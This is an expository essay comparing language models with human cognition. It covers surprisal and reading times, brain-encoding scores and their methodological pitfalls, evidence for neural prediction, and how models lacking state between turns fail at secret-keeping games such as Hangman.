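Recurrent networks have improved since then. *Revenge of the Fallen?* (2024) compared Pythia transformers with two newer designs, the state-space model Mamba and the recurrent network RWKV, matched for size and training data. The newer designs generally predicted the brain response better, but which models best predicted reading times varied by dataset. The earlier result may therefore have been due more to the weakness of older recurrent networks than to a humanlike quality of attention.

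### Larger models fit worse

Oh and Schuler (2022), in *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*, found that larger models predict words better but fit human reading times worse. They tested 17 models from three families, with about 124 million to 66 billion weights, on two sets of data. One came from 181 people reading ten stories at their own pace, and the other from tracking the eyes of ten people reading 67 newspaper editorials. In every family, each larger model fitted worse than the one before.

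The larger models' predictions of reading times were least accurate for names, other nouns and adjectives. After "Elvis", a large model gives "Presley" a probability near 1, so its surprisal is close to zero, but people tend to spend longer on names than on ordinary nouns. Because large models have lower surprisal overall, the statistical procedure also assigns more milliseconds to each bit of surprisal, so it predicts times that are too long for words such as conjunctions. Oh and Schuler suggest that larger models have memorised more of their training text, which makes rare words more predictable for them than for any human reader.

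In *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times*, Oh and Schuler (2023) varied model size and the amount of training text separately. Most models of sizes typical at the time predicted reading times best after about two billion tokens, and more training made their predictions worse. Someone reading 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would need roughly 35 years to read that much text. Llama 3's developers trained it on about 7,500 times as much.

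### Cutting off the context

A large model also remembers the text it is reading better than people do. Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues (2022), in *Context Limitations Make Neural Language Models More Human-Like*, removed this advantage by deleting all but the last few words of the sentence before the model predicted the next one. They compared the resulting surprisal with eye-tracking data in English and Japanese. The table shows the English fit for models given the whole sentence so far and for models given only the previous word. Fit is the average gain in log-likelihood per recorded gaze duration, multiplied by 1,000.

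| Model | Weights | Whole sentence so far | Previous word only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 1.56 billion | 5.6 | 7.4 |
| GPT-2 Large | 774 million | 5.9 | 7.5 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 345 million | 5.8 | 6.7 |
| GPT-2 Small | 117 million | 6.9 | 7.6 |
| Small transformer trained on Wikipedia | 29 million | 7.1 | 7.1 |

All four GPT-2 models predicted human reading better when they lost nearly all their context, and the largest improved most. With the whole sentence, GPT-2 XL was 1.3 points behind GPT-2 Small, but with one word of context it was only 0.2 behind. The smallest English model did not improve, but even the small models improved in Japanese.

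Kuribayashi and colleagues warn against attributing the gap entirely to context. Deleting words also makes a model less confident, and flattening its probabilities in some other way might have a similar effect. Eye movements may also reflect only the shallower parts of reading.

### Too much remembered text or too much attention?

Oh and Linzen (2025), in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, argue that large models fit human reading poorly because they have learned from far more text than any person and remember it better, and because they have better short-term memory for the passage in front of them.

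Cutting the context doesn't separate these explanations, because limiting a model to one word also prevents it from using its memory of a passage. Oh and Schuler's experiment with different amounts of training text is more useful. Their models had the same access to earlier words after ten billion tokens of training as after two billion, so freer access to the passage can't explain why the fit got worse.

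To test the other explanation, researchers have to restrict attention while keeping the training text the same. *Linear Recency Bias During Training Improves Transformers' Fit to Reading Times* (2024) did this by subtracting a penalty from each attention score in proportion to how far back the word was. With a penalty of 0.5 per token, a word four tokens back keeps only about 14% of the weight it would otherwise have relative to the current word. This restriction improved the models' fit to human reading times.

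Christian Clark, who led that work, also took part in a broader test with less encouraging results. In *Beyond Static and Linear*, Bu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers with two or four layers on 10 million, 100 million or 2 billion tokens. They compared ordinary attention with four alternatives: the distance penalty, a window of two to five tokens in each layer, and two methods in which the words in between determine how much attention reaches an earlier word. They then measured how well each model fit six collections of English reading data.

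No restriction significantly improved on ordinary attention in any of the six combinations of model size and training text. The windows were significantly worse in all six, and the distance penalty did better than ordinary attention in only two. Methods based on the words in between performed best in five of the six, which would fit an interference theory of memory, but the differences could be due to chance.

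Thamma and Heilbron (2025) found in *Human-like Fleeting Memory Improves Language Learning but Impairs Reading Time Prediction* that transformers trained with a fading memory learned language better than ordinary transformers but predicted reading times worse. Earlier explanations of why better language models can predict reading times worse did not account for this result.

Model size may explain some of the disagreement. Bu and colleagues' models had at most four layers and were trained for ten passes on at most two billion tokens of text. Among them, the models that predicted words better also fit human reading better. They probably hadn't learned enough to predict words better than people do, so restricting their memory had little excess ability to remove. This would also explain why Kuribayashi and colleagues' smallest English model gained nothing from the restriction, but not why the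 small Japanese models improved.

*N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (2026) reports that models tended to predict reading times better when their predictions were closer to simple counts of which word follows the previous one or two. Extra training and extra context can both move a model away from those counts, so the two explanations may have this in common. The evidence that large models have learned too much text is currently stronger than the evidence that they attend to too much of it at once.

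### Readers do use distant context

Kuribayashi and colleagues gave their models no context from before the current sentence. *Using LMs to Model the Effects of Context and Coreference* (Kajikawa, Ai and colleagues, 2026), which Kuribayashi co-wrote, tested the four GPT-2 models with 1 to 1,023 tokens of context, which could extend into earlier sentences. On most measures, the fit to human reading peaked slightly at about two to four tokens and then dipped. It rose again beyond about 20 tokens and was highest at 500 to 1,000.

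To find out what the models gained from the distant text, Kajikawa and colleagues replaced mentions of recurring characters and things with pronouns. In one story, "Only Blue Throat stayed where he was" became "Only he stayed where he was", so a model could no longer tell who was who. The reading data still came from people who had read the original. For GPT-2 Small with the longest context, the change reduced the fit to that data by 16.5% to 42.4%, depending on the dataset. A control version replaced about as many tokens, but only for things mentioned once. This usually reduced the fit less, although there was no clear difference on the collection with the shortest texts, which averaged two and a half sentences.

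A model that keeps only the last few words is therefore a poor account of human reading too. Perhaps people lose the exact wording quickly but keep track of the characters. Kajikawa and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment doesn't show that GPT-2 tracks characters the way people do.

### One lookup per word

Human memory may be limited more by how much a person can retrieve at once than by how far back it reaches. The smallest GPT-2 computes 144 attention averages for every word, whereas in cue-based theories a reader can make only one or two retrievals. In *A Language Model with Limited Memory Capacity Captures Interference*, Timkey and Linzen (2023) built a recurrent network that computes a single attention average per word.

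They compared it with an experiment in which people memorised a verb, read the beginning of a sentence and judged whether the verb could continue it. After "The drawer with the knife really", the verb "cuts" makes no sense, because drawers don't cut. But people accepted it more often than after "The drawer with the handle really", apparently because they sometimes retrieved "knife" as the subject. People also accepted wrongly plural verbs more often when the noun in that position was plural, and the two effects were additive.

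Timkey and Linzen predicted these mistakes from the share of attention that went to the real subject,

$$\frac{a_{\text{subject}}}{a_{\text{subject}} + a_{\text{other noun}}}$$

where each $a$ is the weight the verb gives to that noun. If "drawer" gets 0.3 and "knife" 0.2, the share is 0.6, and a reader should notice the problem about 60% of the time. The share fell when the other noun matched the verb in meaning or number, as the human pattern would require, and these effects also added up. Nobody had programmed the network with features such as "can cut".

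The network's figures matched people's less well. When neither noun suited the verb, people rejected it 75 to 90% of the time, but the corresponding figures for the network were only 53 to 56%. The network's attention also showed a larger effect for grammatical number than for meaning, while people showed no difference between the two.

This is weaker evidence for a memory limit than it appears, because GPT-2's surprisal showed the same human pattern even though GPT-2 has 144 averages. The single average mainly gives researchers a retrieval step they can inspect. In GPT-2, one average was misled only by number and another only by meaning, so it is unclear which to compare with a person. Also, the human data were judgements, and a model that predicts them may not predict reading times.

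Other researchers look for signs of memory retrieval in reading times. *If Attention Serves as a Cognitive Model of Human Memory Retrieval* (2025) measures the difficulty of retrieval by how widely attention is spread over earlier words. Oh and Schuler had found that this spread in GPT-2 helps predict reading times even after accounting for surprisal. *Timesteps of Mamba Align with Human Reading Times* (Yamamoto, Isono and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for Mamba, which sets a notional duration for each word as it updates its memory. Unlike surprisal, these measures reflect how a network computes its word probabilities.

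### Sentences that mislead the reader

Surprisal predicts reading times much less well for garden-path sentences, such as "The horse raced past the barn fell", than for ordinary ones. Readers take "raced" as the main verb until they reach "fell", then have to reinterpret the sentence as "The horse that was raced past the barn fell". *Why are language models less surprised than humans?* (2026) describes the usual test. Researchers estimate how many milliseconds each bit of surprisal adds to reading time in ordinary sentences, then use that rate to predict the slowdown in garden-path sentences. The predicted slowdowns are far too small, so surprisal does not explain all the difficulty.

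One hypothesis is that models keep more interpretations of a sentence open than people can. A reader who has settled on the wrong interpretation has to start again at "fell", while a model that gave some probability to the correct one has less to revise. The reader's limit would also be one of memory, but on the number of interpretations rather than the number of words.

*An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects* (2026) shows that surprisal can match these slowdowns. The researchers trained existing models further on garden-path sentences so that the models' surprisal matched human reading times. The models then predicted the slowdowns on garden-path sentences they had not seen, and also got better at predicting reading times for ordinary prose. But the researchers also ask what evidence could refute surprisal theory. If training on human reading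 times can build the slowdowns into a model's probabilities, a good fit doesn't establish that people slow down because a word was improbable. They might slow down because they have to reinterpret the sentence.

The same caution applies to models with restricted memory. Better fits with short contexts, together with the interference experiments, are reasonable evidence that an account of human reading needs some memory limit, but they don't show that the best-fitting model reads as people do. GPT-2 XL better predicted how long people looked at the words of a newspaper editorial when it could see only one word at a time. Nobody could follow an editorial that way, and Kuribayashi and colleagues don't claim that people read like that.

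## Does the brain predict the next word as a language model does?

The surprisal a language model assigns to a word helps predict how long people look at that word. The model's internal vectors also partly predict people's brain activity while they read or listen to the same text. Some neuroscientists conclude that brains and language models both process language on the principle of prediction.

That conclusion could mean three things. People may anticipate upcoming words, so that "butter" is active in the mind before anyone says it. The brain may learn language by predicting, using its wrong guesses to adjust its synapses much as training adjusts a model's weights. Or the brain may compute its predictions the way a transformer does. Evidence for anticipation doesn't establish the claims about learning or computation, because people could anticipate words even if they learned them by imitation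 and correction, and a recurrent network can learn by predicting words without computing like a transformer.

### A kite or an airplane

People are good at guessing the next word when asked. In *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models* (Goldstein, Zada and colleagues, 2022), volunteers went through the transcript of a 30-minute podcast and guessed each upcoming word. The study collected 50 guesses for each of about 5,000 words, and on average 28% were right, compared with 6% for always guessing "the". How predictable a word was for people correlated at 0.79 with how predictable it was for GPT-2. The correlation was only 0.46 when GPT-2 was given just the two preceding words, and it levelled off at about 100 words of context, so people also seem to use distant text when they guess.

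Guessing the next word on request may differ from what people do when they read or listen. Psychologists have looked for signs of anticipation in the N400, a change in scalp voltage that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word appears and is larger for unexpected words. *Linguistics and human brain* reports that a word's surprisal predicts the size of the N400. But the N400 comes after the word, so it may only show that an expected word is easier to fit into the sentence once it has arrived.

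In 2005, Katherine DeLong, Thomas Urbach and Marta Kutas tested whether readers predict upcoming words by measuring brain responses to the article before a noun. After "The day was breezy so the boy went outside to fly", most people expect "a kite". The articles "a" and "an" mean the same thing, so a reader who is surprised by "an" must already have expected a word that begins with a consonant sound. DeLong and colleagues reported that the less likely people were to continue a sentence with a given article, the larger the N400 it produced. Their experiment became the best-known evidence for pre-activation, the idea that readers activate a specific word, including its sound, before they see it.

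In *Large-scale replication study reveals a limit on probabilistic prediction in language comprehension*, Nieuwland, Politzer-Ahles and colleagues (2018) repeated the experiment in nine laboratories with 334 participants. They found the expected difference at the nouns, where "airplane" produced a larger N400 than "kite", but not at the articles. Any effect at the articles is probably far smaller than originally reported. This removes the strongest evidence that readers routinely anticipate the sound of a particular word.

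The failure doesn't show that readers anticipate nothing, since they might expect the meaning of "kite" without its sound. Even a reader who confidently expects "kite" has limited reason to be surprised by "an", because the sentence could continue "an old kite". In a passage that *Toward a Neurobiologically Plausible Model of Language-Related, Negative Event-Related Potentials* quotes, DeLong and colleagues say that comprehension probably combines prediction before a word with integration after it. That position is sensible, but it is compatible with almost any size of effect at "a" or "an".

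*Reassessing prediction in the brain*, by Azizpour, Westner and colleagues, describes experiments by Wang and colleagues that provide some evidence that people anticipate meaning. Electrical activity just before a highly predictable noun differed depending on whether the noun would name something animate. But the experiments left a one-second gap before the noun, enough time for about four words of ordinary speech, and this may have encouraged people to guess deliberately.

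### Activity that comes before the word

Goldstein and colleagues also played the same podcast to nine patients with epilepsy, who had electrodes on the surface of the brain for medical reasons, without asking them to guess anything.

To test for anticipation, the researchers gave each word a vector of 50 numbers that reflects its meaning and is the same wherever the word occurs. For each electrode and each moment before or after the start of a word, they fitted a linear map, which estimates the recorded activity as a weighted sum of the 50 numbers. They fitted the weights on 90% of the words, used them to predict the activity for the other 10%, and correlated the predictions with the actual activity. If the map for half a second before a word predicts better than chance, the activity at that moment is related to a word that the listener has not yet heard.

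The predictions were better than chance up to 800 milliseconds before a word began. When GPT-2 guessed a word wrongly, brain activity before the word began matched the wrong guess, and activity afterwards matched the word the speaker said. About 400 milliseconds after a word began, activity was higher for words with higher surprisal. Goldstein and colleagues conclude that the brain continuously predicts the next word and then compares the prediction with what it hears.

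Certain words tend to occur together, so brain activity that reflects only "salt and" will also be related to "pepper", even if the brain anticipates nothing. Goldstein and colleagues removed repeated word pairs and controlled for the previous word, and the effect remained. But Schönmann and colleagues (2025), whose work Azizpour and colleagues summarise, found a similar pattern when they used word vectors to predict the sound of the speech instead of brain activity. A sound recording cannot anticipate anything, so the pattern alone is not evidence of anticipation. The match between brain activity and GPT-2's wrong guesses is better evidence, because nobody spoke those words. However, GPT-2 computes its guesses from the preceding words, so activity that reflects only those words could also match the guesses.

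Azizpour and colleagues reanalysed the podcast recordings and added magnetoencephalography (MEG) recordings of three people, who each listened to ten hours of Sherlock Holmes stories. MEG measures the brain's magnetic fields from outside the head. They removed from each word's vector whatever the eight preceding words could account for, and tested their maps on stretches of the story well separated from those used to fit them. The signal before the word was still there, so correlations between nearby words do not seem to explain it.

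They then applied the map fitted at about 300 milliseconds after the start of a word, when the brain's response was strongest, to the activity before the word. If the brain had activated the word early, the map should have worked there too, but it worked only in a short window just before the word began. When they removed whatever the earlier activity shared with the later activity, the map no longer worked in that window, but most of the signal before the word remained. They conclude that the signal is not pre-activation.

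This is good evidence that the brain does not simply produce its response to a word ahead of time. It is weaker evidence against anticipation, because the brain may represent an expected word differently from one it is hearing. The brain's response also changes so quickly after a word begins that a map fitted at one moment works poorly at others. Azizpour and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves no stable pattern for an early activation to match. It is still unclear what the remaining signal reflects.

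### Eight words ahead

In *Long-range and hierarchical language predictions in brains and algorithms*, Caucheteux, Gramfort and King (2021) proposed that the brain predicts further ahead than a language model does. They used recordings of 304 people who each listened to about 70 minutes of short stories in a functional MRI (fMRI) scanner, which tracks slow changes in blood flow that follow brain activity. GPT-2's vector for the current word predicted part of this signal. Adding vectors for seven upcoming words improved the prediction. The improvement was largest, at 23% on average, when the last of those words was eight words ahead. This distance was slightly longer for areas at the front of the brain than for areas nearer the ears.

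Because a listener can't know which words are coming, Caucheteux and colleagues repeated the analysis with words that GPT-2 generated in place of the real upcoming words. The gain was smaller but similar, and random vectors produced no gain.

Azizpour and colleagues tried the same analysis on their faster recordings and found no evidence of prediction. Adding the next word's vector helped only from about 250 milliseconds after the current word began. Words came every 230 to 240 milliseconds on average, so by then the listener was already hearing the next word. Adding the vectors of earlier words did help, which suggests that the brain keeps processing a word after the next one has started.

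Azizpour and colleagues blame the difference on timing. Each fMRI measurement covered 1.5 seconds of speech, or about eight words by their estimate, and Caucheteux and colleagues averaged the word vectors over that period. The best distance was also eight words, which is suspicious. Azizpour and colleagues allow that fMRI might show anticipation of a passage's general meaning, which changes slowly enough for a scanner to record and which faster methods may miss. That would be a different ability from predicting the next word.

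### How researchers make a brain score

The claims about learning and computation rest mostly on comparisons between many models. In *The neural architecture of language*, Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues (2021) tested 43 language models, from simple word vectors to transformers, to find out which best predict activity recorded in the brain's language network and what the best models have in common.

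They gave each model the text that people had read or heard and saved the model's internal vectors. Like Goldstein and colleagues, they then fitted a linear map from the vectors to the brain recordings on part of the text and tested it on the rest. GPT-2 XL, one of the largest models they tested, has 1,600 numbers in each vector, while one of their experiments had only 384 sentences. With so many adjustable weights, a map can fit almost any set of recordings, so it has to be tested on text that wasn't used to fit it.

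Brain recordings are also noisy, so even a perfect model could not predict them exactly. The researchers therefore estimated a noise ceiling $c$, the highest correlation that any model could reach given how reliable the recordings are, and divided by it:

$$\text{brain score} = \frac{r(\hat{y}, y)}{c}$$

Here $y$ is the recorded activity, $\hat{y}$ is the activity that the map predicts, and $r$ is the correlation between them. The results for GPT-2 XL, the best model overall, look less dramatic once one multiplies the ceiling back in:

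| Recordings | Noise ceiling | Brain score | Correlation before dividing (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| fMRI, reading short passages | 0.32 | close to 100% | 0.32 |
| Electrodes, reading single sentences | 0.17 | close to 100% | 0.17 |
| fMRI, listening to stories | 0.20 | 32% | 0.06 |

A brain score near 100% therefore means that the model predicts nearly all that can be predicted in recordings of that quality. For the passages, that is about a tenth of the variation in the signal.

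Models that predicted the next word better tended to have higher brain scores, with an average correlation of 0.44. Skill at other language tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical or whether one sentence follows from another, did not correlate with higher scores. Schrimpf and colleagues took this as evidence that the brain's language system is optimised for prediction. They also found that an untrained GPT-2 XL, with random weights, still scored about 51%, and suggested that the transformer's design may itself be somewhat brain-like.

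### A feature with no language in it

Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024), in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, reanalysed the same recordings, focusing on the passages. Each passage had three or four sentences, which Schrimpf and colleagues had randomly assigned to fitting or testing. A map might therefore be fitted to the first and third sentences of a passage and tested on the second. Brain activity measured by fMRI changes slowly, so neighbouring sentences produce similar recordings whatever their content.

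To see how much this mattered, Feghhi and colleagues built a feature that contained no language and recorded only which sentences belonged to the same passage and how close together they were. With the random division, this feature predicted the recordings better than GPT-2 XL did. It also accounted for about 82% of what GPT-2 XL explained in one experiment and 63% in the other. When they kept whole passages together, the ranking of GPT-2 XL's layers nearly reversed, and the middle layers went from worst to best.

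They also explained why untrained networks score so well on the passages. Researchers represented each sentence by the sum of its token vectors. Even random weights shift these vectors in a consistent direction, so a longer sentence gives a larger total, and the vectors that encode each token's position indicate where the sentence falls in the passage. Sentence length and position together predicted the recordings better than any combination that included the untrained network. The untrained scores on this dataset are therefore not evidence that the transformer design is brain-like.

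Training improved the model's score on the passages, but most of the trained model's score came from sentence length, sentence position and word vectors that ignore context. Information about word sense in context and sentence structure added a little more.

Goldstein and colleagues also divided their words at random, so the same doubt applies to their results. Azizpour and colleagues kept their test text separate and still found a signal before the word. Random division therefore seems to be a much more serious problem for the near-perfect scores on the passages than for the finding that language models predict brain activity at all.

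### Does a good fit reveal a shared goal?

Even if models that predict the next word better also fit the brain better, the brain might not be trying to predict words. Antonello and Huth (2024), in *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?*, compared 97 sets of vectors from language models, translation systems and programs that label grammar. Five people each listened to about five hours of podcasts in a scanner, and the maps were tested on stories that were not used to fit them. How well the vectors fit the brain correlated at 0.85 with how well they predicted the next word, a stronger correlation than in the earlier study.

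But fit to the brain also correlated at 0.86 with how well each set of vectors could predict the other 96. Antonello and Huth suggest that vectors fit the brain when they hold a wide range of information about language, and that learning to predict text is one good way to acquire that information. To show that such correlations prove little about the brain's goals, they also measured how well each set predicted the internal vectors of a system that translates English into German. This correlated with fit to the brain at 0.78, although none of the listeners spoke fluent German, and it is no reason to think that the brain's language system aims to translate English into German.

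They also compared layers within GPT-2. The last layer is the best at predicting the next word, but in the smallest model the ninth of the twelve layers fit brain activity better. Adding the last layer to the ninth did not improve the fit anywhere in the cortex. If some region held predictions in the form GPT-2 uses, the last layer should have improved the fit there.

A defender of the prediction theory can reply that the brain predicts meanings instead of particular words, and Antonello and Huth find this quite plausible. But they object that the theory then needs to state what evidence would count against it. They say their results count against treating the fit between language models and brain activity as evidence that the brain predicts, but not against the idea that it does.

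In *Language models and brains align due to more than next-word prediction*, Merlin and Toneva (2022) tried to separate next-word prediction from other possible reasons that language models match brain activity. They used brain scans recorded while eight people read a chapter of *Harry Potter*, one word every half second. When they scrambled the order of the words given to three small GPT-2 models, the models predicted the next word less well and fitted the scans less well. The words were the same, so the decline must have come from something that depends on their order.

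They then trained the models further on other parts of the chapter, and stopped when scrambling reduced the new versions' predictive skill by about as much as it had reduced the originals'. Scrambling still reduced the new versions' fit to the brain by more than the originals' in two language areas. Merlin and Toneva attribute the extra loss to the meaning of phrases, as in the difference between "Harry throws the broom" and "The broom throws Harry". Their argument assumes that fit rises in proportion to predictive skill, which is only roughly true, and the effect shrank in larger models. Still, the result suggests that a model's fit to the brain can improve without a matching improvement in prediction.

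*Larger language models better align with neural representations of natural language* reports that larger models predict brain activity better, whereas their surprisal fits reading times worse. The two findings need not conflict. Surprisal is a single number, so if a model predicts names too well, no other information can correct for it. A brain score uses the model's whole vector, and the map from that vector to brain activity can ignore whatever the brain lacks. When Schrimpf and colleagues predicted reading times from whole vectors, the models that were better at next-word prediction also fitted reading times better.

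### Learning from wrong guesses

None of these comparisons measures learning. A later paper on brain recordings, *Temporal structure of natural language processing in the human brain*, lists learning by error correction among the principles of language models for which researchers have begun to find counterparts in the brain. Goldstein and colleagues had been more cautious, reporting a signal that grows with surprise and leaving it to future studies to determine whether the brain uses such signals to learn language. A system must detect its errors to learn from them, but it could also detect them just to reread a sentence or ask a speaker to repeat it.

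*Brain-AI convergence*, a review, argues that experience can teach language functions that many linguists thought had to be innate. This makes learning by prediction more plausible, but it doesn't show that children learn that way. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, cite an estimate that a person takes in 30 million to 400 million words by age 20, thousands of times fewer than a large model reads in training. This gap doesn't rule out learning by prediction, since some small models learn a good deal of grammar from 100 million words. A direct test of whether people learn by prediction would vary how surprising new words are and measure how well people learn them.

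### Similar information, different machinery

The claim that the brain computes like a transformer has the least support of the three. A linear map can show that a model's vectors and a brain region contain some of the same information, but not how either one produced it, just as finding 340 on two people's scratch paper would not show that they had multiplied in the same way. Goldstein and colleagues say that the brain probably implements its predictions differently. They note that transformers process words in parallel, whereas the brain largely handles them one after another, and they call transformers biologically unfeasible.

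In the May preprint *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*, Jia (2026) proposes four stricter tests. A model's vectors have to predict brain activity better than controls such as random vectors of the same size or vectors shifted in time. Their pattern of fit across brain regions has to match that of recordings from another person or session. Removing a particular kind of information from the vectors has to worsen the predictions that depend on it. The fit also has to approach the level of agreement between one brain recording and another. None of the 146 final comparisons passed. An artificial signal that Jia planted in simulated data did pass all four tests, which shows that passing was possible.

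Jia is right that a good prediction score doesn't establish the stronger claims, but the negative result is hard to generalise from. Only 35 of the 414 initial comparisons had a positive correlation with brain activity. One of the main datasets seems to be the podcast recordings in which Goldstein's and Azizpour's groups both found consistent positive correlations, so the vectors Jia analysed may have captured less than those in other studies. Jia does not claim that language models can never match the brain.

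### What the predictions are for

A base model is a language model trained only to predict text, with the single goal of lowering its average surprisal. If a doctor's letter reads "the lump is" and the model gives "benign" and "malignant" a probability of one half each, either word has a surprisal of 1 bit. An unexpected "an" elsewhere in the letter, with a probability of one quarter, has a surprisal of 2 bits. The patient cares far more about the diagnosis than about "an", but the training goal depends only on surprisal, not on how much each word matters.

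People listen to find out what someone means, and often to decide what to do or say next. They speak because they want someone else to know, feel or do something. *A shared linguistic space for transmitting our thoughts from brain to brain* notes that communication tends to be more successful when the listener's brain activity follows the speaker's more closely. Xie and Alanwar describe experiments in which one person repeatedly describes abstract figures to a partner. One figure starts as "a person who's ice skating, except they're sticking two arms out in front" and becomes "the ice skater", because the partner now knows which figure that means. A base model trained on transcripts of the game could learn to expect the shorter phrase, but its training would reward predicting the right words whether or not the partner picked the right figure.

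Prediction is still useful for these human purposes. People in conversation reply with almost no gap, which would be difficult if they didn't anticipate how a sentence would end. Schrimpf and colleagues similarly describe the language system as predicting in order to extract meaning efficiently. Goldstein and colleagues add that the brain probably learns from several objectives at once, on different timescales. Predicting words is therefore at most one way people understand them, whereas a base model learns whatever it knows about meaning because that helps it predict.

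Developers usually train a base model further before releasing it, rewarding replies that people prefer or answers that are correct. Those goals are closer to the ones people have in conversation. But most of the brain studies here used GPT-2, a 2019 model trained only to predict text, so they provide little evidence about whether the further training makes a model more or less like the brain.

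## Does it matter that a model keeps nothing between calls and stops learning after training?

People carry unspoken thoughts from one moment to the next and keep learning. A released model does neither, because it keeps no private state between calls and its weights stay fixed.

### Thinking of a number

In a guessing game, one player thinks of a number between 1 and 100. The other tries to guess it, and hears only "higher" or "lower" after each wrong guess. A person thinking of the number picks one, perhaps 37, and keeps it in mind.

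In a number-guessing game, a standard model that answers immediately has nowhere to store a secret number. Suppose the first guess is 60. The network computes a probability for each reply, and the program randomly picks "lower". That is the only random step, and it produces only that word. Nothing in the transcript, or in the cache that the model computes from it, favours 37 over 12 as the secret number. On the next turn, the model receives the same text with a new guess added.

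The model could still play perfectly. Of the 100 numbers, 59 are below 60, so it could say "lower" with a probability of 59%. If the next guess is 41, then 40 of the remaining 59 numbers are below it, and the model could say "lower" with a probability of 40/59. The chance that it says "lower" both times is

$$\frac{59}{100} \times \frac{40}{59} = \frac{40}{100},$$

which is exactly the chance that a number picked at random at the start is below 41. The guesser could not distinguish this model from a player who had a number in mind. In the terms of the multiplication example, the two players would be weakly equivalent but would not take the same steps.

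To play like this, a model has to keep its replies consistent. Mozer and colleagues give an example in which Gemini 3, in its fast mode, did not. It answered "lower" to 60 and 41 and then "higher" to 70, so the number had to be both below 41 and above 70. The model failed to work out which numbers its earlier replies had left open. A lack of private memory was not the problem, because everything it needed was in the transcript.

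In a second game, Gemini 3 in its thinking mode chose 42 in its written reasoning and answered "lower" to a guess of 60. When the user then guessed 42, it answered "lower" again. Mozer and colleagues say the model failed to use the 42, which was part of its input by then. But chat programs commonly delete a model's reasoning after each turn. If Gemini's program did so, the second "lower" was consistent with everything still in the model's input. Mozer and colleagues add that other developers may have trained their models out of this mistake.

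### What lasts, and for how long

"Keeps nothing" is too simple, because how long information lasts depends on where the system puts it.

| Period | What a standard chat model has | What a person has |
|---|---|---|
| Within one reply | All the text so far, including its own reasoning | Working memory and lasting memories |
| Between turns | The visible conversation, plus the reasoning if the program sends it back | The same, including thoughts they never voiced |
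| Between conversations | Nothing, unless a program adds saved notes | Memories of earlier conversations |
| Permanently | The weights, which do not change with use | Synapses, which do |

The second and third rows depend on the program around the model. Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) report in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* that standard chat interfaces discard the reasoning between turns, partly because it is long and would soon fill the context window. They found that three products from late 2025, ChatGPT (with GPT-5.1), Gemini 3 and Claude (with Sonnet 4.5), all failed to hold on to a secret word. A company can change this behaviour by sending the reasoning back with the next call, without changing the model. Some assistants, including ChatGPT, can also save notes about a user and add them to later conversations.

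### Hangman with and without a notebook

In Hangman, the host picks a secret word and reveals where each correctly guessed letter occurs. Baldelli and colleagues proved that a model hosting the game, if it sees only the public conversation, cannot guarantee both that the conversation leaves the word undetermined and that the model's replies fit a word fixed at the start.

Suppose the board shows "_ a _ e" and the word could be "cake" or "game". The player guesses K. If the word is "cake", the host must fill in the K, and if it is "game", the host must say that there is none. The model's reply $y_t$ is a draw from

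$$y_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid H_{t-1}, x_t),$$

where $H_{t-1}$ is the conversation so far, $x_t$ is the new guess and $\pi$ gives the probability of each reply. The conversation is the same whichever word is the secret, so the probabilities are the same too. They can't make the K certain in one case and impossible in the other.

The proof applies equally to people. A relay of volunteers who each read the transcript, answered one guess and left could not keep a secret word either. The proof does not cover a model that always chooses "cake" after the same opening, because it could work out the same choice again on every call. However, anyone who played twice with that opening would know the word.

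As in the number game, a single game may not reveal the problem, so Baldelli and colleagues made copies of the conversation after four turns. In one copy, they asked the model for its word. In the others, they asked whether it was a particular word, using five candidates that fitted the board, including the word the model had given. A model passed if it said yes only to its own word. They ran the same test on a second task, in which the model plays a patient with a hidden illness so that a medical student can practise diagnosis.

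They tested four open reasoning models, with 50 runs of each combination. Without their earlier reasoning, the models passed 2 to 12% of the Hangman runs. With all of it left in the input, they passed 82 to 98%, but the reasoning took up about ten times as much space as the other methods. They proposed giving the model a short private notebook, usually under 100 tokens, which it rewrites after every turn and the program adds to the next input. This raised the pass rates to 76 to 100%. Letting the model decide when to update its notes worked less well.

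Four existing memory add-ons passed only 0 to 14% of Hangman runs. They save facts from the conversation and look them up later, but the secret word never appears in the conversation. On the diagnosis task, one add-on reached 50% with the larger GPT-OSS model, compared with 26% for the model alone, so the claim that the add-ons perform no better than a plain model is a little too strong. Even with the notebook, one Qwen model passed only 18% of the diagnosis runs, and it passed 16% even when it kept all its reasoning, largely because it tended to tell the student what the illness was.

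The medical example is more worrying, since a student could question such a patient for an hour without noticing that it had no illness. But a notebook of a few dozen words largely fixes the problem in the better models, without any change to the transformer. The lack of private state between turns therefore comes from how companies run these models.

### A fast memory and a slow one

Learning from years of experience is a much larger task than keeping a secret for ten minutes. According to the influential theory of complementary learning systems, which James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly set out in 1995, brains do this with two systems. The hippocampus, a structure deep in the temporal lobes, quickly stores particular episodes and gives similar ones distinct codes. The cortex learns slowly and builds general knowledge from what many episodes have in common. The hippocampus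 replays stored episodes, often during sleep, and the cortex gradually absorbs them.

One reason to have two systems is that a single network that learns quickly also forgets quickly. Suppose a network has learned from mixed examples that robins and sparrows are birds and can fly. If it then trains only on the fact that penguins are birds and can't fly, this changes the weights it uses for all birds, and it may start to predict that robins can't fly. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Mixing a few penguin examples into a long series of other birds avoids it but takes time, so a second system has to store the penguin examples in the meantime.

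In the simplest mapping, a model's context window corresponds to the hippocampus and its weights to the cortex. The window takes in a new fact at once, word for word, without disturbing anything else. The weights hold general knowledge acquired slowly from a huge mixture of text. But the mapping fails at the link between the two, because nothing transfers the window's contents into the weights.

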